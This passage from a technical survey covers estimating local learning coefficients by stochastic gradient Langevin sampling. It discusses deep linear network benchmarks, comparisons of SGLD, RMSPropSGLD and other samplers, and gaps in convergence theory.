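Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's equality between λ and half the codimension concerns the optimal set as a whole. They wrote that they expected it to hold locally at every optimal parameter and planned to return to the question. *From Global to Local* states the local rule for equal widths as a theorem, based on their ideas, but gives no proof. It also credits them, in a remark, with observing the local equality, but cites their global theorem. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published proof of the local rule.

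Much of it nevertheless follows from established results. The LLC is never more than half the local codimension, so the rule's value is at least an upper bound. Equality holds in these cases:

- Two-layer networks of any widths and true rank, by the formula derived above.
- Every optimal parameter on a largest component, where both sides equal λ. This includes the special parameters, which lie on every component.
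- Typical points of any other component, when all widths are equal. Counting threads shows that the derivative of the product has rank equal to the component's codimension there, so K is comparable to a sum of that many squares.

In the remaining cases, the network has three or more matrices, and the optimal parameter is not on a largest component and has lower ranks than is typical of its component. If the rule fails in one of these cases, the true LLC lies between λ and the value the rule gives.

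Some of these cases can be settled by hand, including the example with LLC 6.5, where two components of codimension 13 cross. Suitable changes of basis leave 12 plain coordinates from W_3 and one function uv, where u vanishes when W_1 is singular and v vanishes when W_2 is singular. The plain coordinates contribute 6 and uv contributes 1/2, so the LLC is 6.5 with multiplicity 2, as the rule predicts. A general proof would have to cover more complicated crossings, where the error may not split into such simple pieces.

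## Testing local estimators on deep linear networks (2023 to 2026)

For most trained networks, the LLC can only be estimated by sampling. Without a known value for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a sampler has run long enough, and tuning it can be demanding, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* points out. Deep linear networks became the standard check because Aoyagi's formula gives λ for any widths, depth and true rank, takes almost no time to compute, and applies to networks as large as those in practical use. For example, a network of eleven 3,000×3,000 matrices has 99 million weights. If the true rank is 1,500, the formula gives λ = 3,988,637, about a twelfth of half the parameter count (49.5 million).

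### The estimator

In 2023, Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei proposed a way to estimate the LLC with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that needs only small batches of data at each step. In the version that Lau and colleagues published in 2025, the procedure at a parameter w* is:

1. Start the sampler at w*, usually the end point of training.
2. Add a Gaussian pull towards w*, so that the target density is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log n. The number γ sets the strength of the pull.
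3. At each step, draw a batch of m examples, compute the gradient of the batch loss L_m, and change the weights by

   Δw = −(ε/2) [nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise

   where ε is the step size and the noise has variance ε in each coordinate.
4. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and compute

   λ̂ = nβ(average loss − L_n(w*))

The last line is the temperature relation behind WBIC, applied near one parameter instead of over the whole posterior. Computing the gradient also produces the batch loss, which the estimator reuses, so each sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step. For the 99-million-weight network above and a million observations, nβ is 72,382, so an estimate equal to λ corresponds to a rise of about 55 in the average squared error, summed over the 3,000 outputs.

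The Gaussian pull replaces a strict boundary around w*, which would be hard to enforce. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still converges to the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof and exact conditions to future work.

### What the settings do

A single direction in which the loss rises as ½hw² shows how most of the settings affect the result. An exact estimator would get 1/2 from this direction. Let κ = nβh and x = ε(κ + γ)/2. If the sampler uses exact gradients, the direction's average contribution after t steps is

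½ × κ/(κ+γ) × 1/(1 − x/2) × (1 − (1−x)^(2t))

The first fraction is the effect of the pull, the second is the error from taking finite steps, and the last bracket measures how far the chain has converged.

The step size ε matters most, according to Lau and colleagues. At x = 0.2, the second fraction makes the contribution 11 per cent too large. At x = 2 or more, the weights grow without limit and eventually become NaN ("not a number"). The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others. If ε is too small, the flatter directions have not settled when the chain ends, and the estimate is too low.

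To detect steps that are too large, Lau and colleagues borrow the acceptance test of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA uses the test to reject inaccurate steps, but here it serves only as a diagnostic, and they recommend an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their appendix then advises a larger step when acceptance is too low and a smaller one when it is too high, which is the wrong way round.)

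The chain must run until the loss stops rising, and even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is much too low. In the tests on linear networks, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 per cent of each chain.

A strong pull keeps the chain so close to w* that the loss hardly affects its path. If the pull is too weak, the chain can reach parameters with a lower loss than w*, and the estimate can become negative. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ from 1 to 10 and used γ = 1 in the tests. At that value, under the pull alone, each weight would have a standard deviation of 1. But along a direction where the loss is constant, a chain of T steps moves only about √(Tε), which for their settings is between 0.03 and 0.07. The size of the neighbourhood therefore depended mainly on the step size and the chain length, and hardly on γ.

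Small batches reduce the computation per step but add noise to the gradient. If C is the variance of the gradient from one example, the variance of this noise is ε(nβ)²C/(4m) times that of the noise SGLD injects. With a million observations, batches of 500 and ε = 5×10⁻⁸, the ratio is 0.13C. The extra noise spreads the chain more widely, which raises the estimate.

The usual inverse temperature is 1/log n, but Watanabe's theorem also allows β_0/log n for any positive constant β_0. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) explain that researchers often use other values for large networks because SGLD then behaves better. They argue that β acts as a resolution setting because the estimates do not respond to patterns in the data that are too weak. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that 1/log n was too small for stable estimates in its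 experiments, and that changing β changed the results. The main tests on linear networks all used 1/log n, so they do not show how accurate the estimator is at other temperatures.

### The first large test

The 2023 version of the paper compared the estimator with exact values only for toy models with two parameters. For a network with about two million parameters, it showed that repeated runs gave similar estimates, but not that the estimates were accurate. In 2024, Furman and Lau set out to check the estimator's accuracy on large networks. The 2025 version of the original paper, which Furman co-authored, describes the same linear-network experiment, so the two papers count as one test.

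The experimenters drew the number of matrices and every layer width at random. They filled each matrix with independent standard normal entries and then, with probability one half, reduced it to a random rank. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the outputs were those of the network itself, without added noise. The batch size was 500. The other settings depended on the size of the network:

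| Parameters, roughly | Matrices | Layer widths | Step size | Steps | Observations | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
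| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

Across the 545 networks, the estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely over several orders of magnitude. The agreement held when the chain started at a parameter found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent instead of at the true parameter, which is not available in practice.

The test was easier than a real application in several ways. Without noise in the outputs, every example's gradient is zero at an optimal parameter, so batch noise is small near the start of the chain. The bias of ν/log n that lowered Watanabe's one-temperature estimates also disappears, because it comes from fitting noise. The advice on settings came largely from the authors' experience with linear networks, where they knew the right answer. They tuned the settings once for each size class, and some chains still diverged.

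Furman and Lau also tested whether small batches distort the estimate. They compared SGLD on batches of 32 with MALA on the full data, using a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger data sets. The exact LLC of this network is unknown, so the comparison shows only that small batches barely changed the estimate, not that the estimate was accurate.

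In another experiment, Furman and Lau multiplied the weights of one ReLU layer by a factor and divided those of the next by the same factor, which leaves the function and the LLC unchanged. The estimates also stayed the same as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but only because they gave each layer a step size matched to the rescaling. A single step size would have had to be impractically small to suit the steeper layer.

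They also followed a linear network through training from very small initial weights. Such a network learns a map of rank 1, then rank 2 and so on, with a plateau in the loss at each stage. A modified version of the estimator rose at each drop in the loss, as expected, since λ increases with the rank. The loss already shows these stages, so the experiment tests the estimator but reveals nothing new about training.

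### Comparing an estimate with the right value

Lau and colleagues ran the estimator at randomly generated optimal parameters but compared the results with λ, the smallest LLC of any optimal parameter. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland object that λ is only a lower bound on the true LLC at those parameters.

The LLC can be considerably larger than λ. If one of ten 100×100 matrices has rank 50 and the others are invertible, the LLC is that of ordinary regression, 100²/2 = 5,000, while Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 4,437.5 for a true rank of 50. A perfect estimate of the LLC would appear 13 per cent too high compared with λ, and an estimate that matched λ would be 11 per cent too low. The gap is usually smaller when several matrices have reduced rank, and it is zero when the true rank equals the smallest layer width.

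Errors of this size are hard to see on the logarithmic axes of the main plot, which covers networks from a thousand to a hundred million parameters. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the estimator finds the right order of magnitude and tracks λ across sizes. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate to within a few per cent, because the relative errors plotted in the appendix are measured from λ.

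Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark avoids the mismatch by testing samplers at special parameters, where the LLC equals λ, and at generic ones, where the rank pattern determines the LLC. Some of the LLC values at generic parameters depend on the unproved local rule.

### Five samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers that work with small batches:

- **SGLD**, as described above.
- **RMSPropSGLD**, which divides the step size of each weight by a running average of the size of its gradient, as the RMSProp training method does.
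- **AdamSGLD**, which does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps.
- **SGHMC**, which gives the weights momentum and applies friction.
- **SGNHT**, which has momentum too, but adjusts the friction as it runs.

All the layers of a network had the same width. The benchmark drew that width and the number of matrices at random from these ranges:

| Class | Matrices | Width |
|---|---|---|
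| Generic, up to about 10,000 parameters | 2–5 | 5–50 |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

For special parameters, the true rank was drawn uniformly between zero and half the width. The singular values of each random change of basis were kept between about 0.61 and 1.65 so that the weights stayed numerically manageable.

Each experiment used 100 learning problems, a million observations, batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. Each problem had one chain of 50,000 steps, and the estimate used only the last tenth of them. The baseline was the loss on the chain's first batch instead of on the full data set, which saves computation but makes the baseline noisy. Since nβ is 72,382, an error of 0.001 in the baseline changes the estimate by 72.

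Hitchcock and Hoogland repeated the estimates over a range of step sizes, instead of choosing one for each class, and plotted the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, so a positive error means the estimate is too low. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. A user who did not know λ would be unlikely to find the right step size, and could not rely on it even if they did.

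RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and balanced average error and spread better. The formula for a single quadratic direction suggests why. Some directions in a deep network are much steeper than others, so a single step size small enough to be safe for the steepest barely explores the flattest. Both samplers reduce this problem by using separate step sizes.

The advantage was clear for the 1M and 10M classes, smaller at 100M, and less certain at 100K. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on problem size.

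They also counted how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly by LLC. Many applications need only the correct ranking, because they track changes in the LLC over training. The two adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes, at least in the larger networks. These samplers began to rank networks correctly at step sizes still too small for accurate values, so an estimate can be useful for comparisons even when its value is wrong.

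The paper favors RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD mainly because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD produces spikes in the loss and estimates far above the ceiling of d/2, while AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without obvious warning.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used the linear benchmark to tune a sampler for a different quantity, the influence of individual training examples, choosing settings that reproduced the exact LLC of a linear network. RMSPropSGLD again did better than plain SGLD, and within a certain range it was insensitive to its two extra settings, the decay rate of the running average and a small constant that prevents division by zero.

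### Special and generic parameters

The ranking of the samplers changes when one compares special and generic parameters in small networks. For this comparison, Hitchcock and Hoogland ran each sampler at the step size that gave the best average accuracy, chosen separately for each kind of parameter.

| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with a large spread | Accurate |
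| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate, with more spread | Accurate, with less spread |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Slightly too high | Systematically too high, with less spread |

SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall at this size. In larger networks, the adaptive samplers outperform them at special parameters, but nobody knows whether they also do so at generic parameters, because there are no exact values to compare against.

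Plain SGLD probably gives low estimates at special parameters because the loss is so flat there. After the true rank is removed, all L matrices are zero, and the remaining loss is of order 2L in their entries. The gradient is almost zero near the start, so the chain has to diffuse some distance before the loss rises noticeably. A larger step size would speed up the diffusion, but Hitchcock and Hoogland found that it mostly caused more runs to fail.

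A multiplicity θ above 1 also lowers the estimate, but this effect is too small to be the main cause in most of these networks. By the earlier expansion, the reduction is about (θ − 1)/log(nβ). With at most five matrices, θ is at most 7, so the reduction is at most about 0.5. This could matter at width 5, where λ can be as low as 7.5, but not at width 50, where λ is at least 750.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' high estimates at generic parameters. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that SGLD with very small steps drifts from less singular parts of the optimal set towards more singular ones, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. A chain that moved from a generic parameter towards a special one would give too low an estimate, not too high. However, that theory covers plain SGLD. When the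 step size depends on the chain's position, as it does in the adaptive samplers, exact sampling requires an additional drift term. Hitchcock and Hoogland's implementations omit this term, which is a further source of bias.

### A check on a language model

To see whether the advantages of RMSPropSGLD carry over to a nonlinear network, Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a small transformer on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The transformer had four attention layers with eight heads each and no other layers. They estimated the LLC of individual attention heads at several points in training, varying only one head's weights at a time. For each sampler they tried four step sizes, from 0.0001 to 0.003.

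The published curves of LLC against training time are for the second head in the third layer. They were similar over a range of step sizes with RMSPropSGLD but inconsistent with plain SGLD. The loss also had fewer spikes with RMSPropSGLD. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

No exact LLC is available for an attention head, so this check measures stability, not accuracy. A sampler can be consistently wrong, as the adaptive ones were at generic parameters of linear networks. The result is still a good reason to prefer RMSPropSGLD when tuning is difficult.

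### Why the convergence theorems do not apply

No theory yet explains why these samplers are accurate on linear networks. SGLD approximates a continuous random process whose long-run distribution is the desired posterior. With a fixed step size, it settles on a slightly different distribution because of the finite steps and the batch noise, as *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) explains. Theorems guarantee convergence to the posterior if the step size decreases over time, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) mentions. But the estimators above keep the basic step size fixed, and the theorems also restrict how fast the gradient may grow.

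Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate these restrictions. Each entry of the product W_L ··· W_1 is a polynomial of degree L in the weights, and the loss is quadratic in these entries. With probability one over the data, the highest-degree terms do not cancel, so L_n has degree 2L and its gradient has degree 2L − 1.

Many theorems assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between two parameters. A polynomial gradient satisfies this everywhere only if its degree is at most 1, which requires L = 1. Another common assumption is that the squared gradient is at most a constant times some function V with bounded second derivatives. Such a V grows at most quadratically, while the squared gradient has degree 4L − 2, so again L must be 1. Adding the Gaussian pull does not remove either restriction, because its gradient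 is only linear.

This is a problem with the algorithm as well as the proofs. A 2011 theorem by Martin Hutzenthaler, Arnulf Jentzen and Peter Kloeden shows that the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which is SGLD with full gradients, diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

The smallest network shows how this can happen while short runs still work. Let the loss be a²b², and suppose that both weights equal w. Ignoring the noise and the pull, one step of SGLD changes each weight to

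w(1 − εnβw²)

If εnβw² is greater than 2, the new value is larger in size than the old one, and the next step makes it larger still. With ε = 5×10⁻⁸ and a million observations, this happens when |w| is larger than about 23.5. A chain of 50,000 steps that starts near zero has practically no chance of getting that far, but a theorem about an unlimited run still has to cover such points.

Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore call for local convergence theorems, which would describe a chain that stays near its starting point for a limited time. Restricting the weights to a bounded region might make the existing proofs valid, but it would not explain the experiments, which use a Gaussian pull that has no boundary. For the same reason, Watanabe's theorem that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased does not strictly apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central question which region a chain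 effectively explores. The calculation of √(Tε) above suggests that, in flat directions, step size and chain length largely determine that region.

### Beyond linear networks

Linear networks are only mildly singular. In other models the loss can be much flatter around the optimal parameters, and this flatness slows SGLD down.

The cubic network in Graziani's note has an error proportional to (ba³)², and its LLC at the optimal parameter a = 0, b = 1 is 1/6. Lau and colleagues used ε = 5×10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps and nβ = 72,382 for linear networks with a million parameters. With these settings, a chain on the cubic network has to diffuse to a = 0.15, where nβa⁶ is about 1, before the loss matters. That takes about 480,000 steps, nearly ten times the length of the chain. On the linear network ab, the chain only has to diffuse to a = 0.004, which takes about 280 steps.

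After the 50,000 steps, the estimate for the cubic network would be about 0.015, less than a tenth of the correct value. The same settings would give a good estimate for the linear network at the same point. A careful user might notice that the loss was still rising, but could miss this in a large network if all but a few directions had already settled.

Furman and Lau likewise caution that the accuracy they found on linear networks does not necessarily extend to nonlinear ones. They write that testing this will require substantial new mathematics, since no exact LLCs are available for deep nonlinear networks.

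The same shortage of known values limits tests of new estimators. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, adapts Imai's variance formula to small batches. The formula needs no baseline loss, which helps during training, when the current parameter may not be a minimum. On a slope, the usual estimator can become negative just because the chain moves downhill. But batch noise adds to the variance of the loss, so Cai evaluates several batches at the same parameter, measures how much their losses differ, and subtracts that part of the variance.

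Cai checked the method, called SIVE, on the functions u² and u²v², the latter being the error of the smallest linear network. Both have an LLC of 1/2, but at Cai's temperature and pull strength the exact variance for u²v² corresponds to about 0.42, because u²v² has multiplicity 2. SIVE recovered the finite-temperature targets in these toy tests. The tests used exact gradients to move the chain, so they checked the correction for noisy losses but not how batch noise affects the sampler.

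Cai then applied SIVE to five training runs of a network that classifies handwritten digits. After 40 passes through the data, the noise correction removed 77.5 per cent of the raw variance. In all five runs, the corrected value fell until partway through training and then rose, while the raw variance kept falling from pass 40 to pass 100. Cai does not present these values as LLCs, because the parameters need not be minima and the results depend on the strength of the pull.

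Exact values for other kinds of models would allow a broader benchmark. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) provides some and lists running the SGLD estimator on those models as future work.
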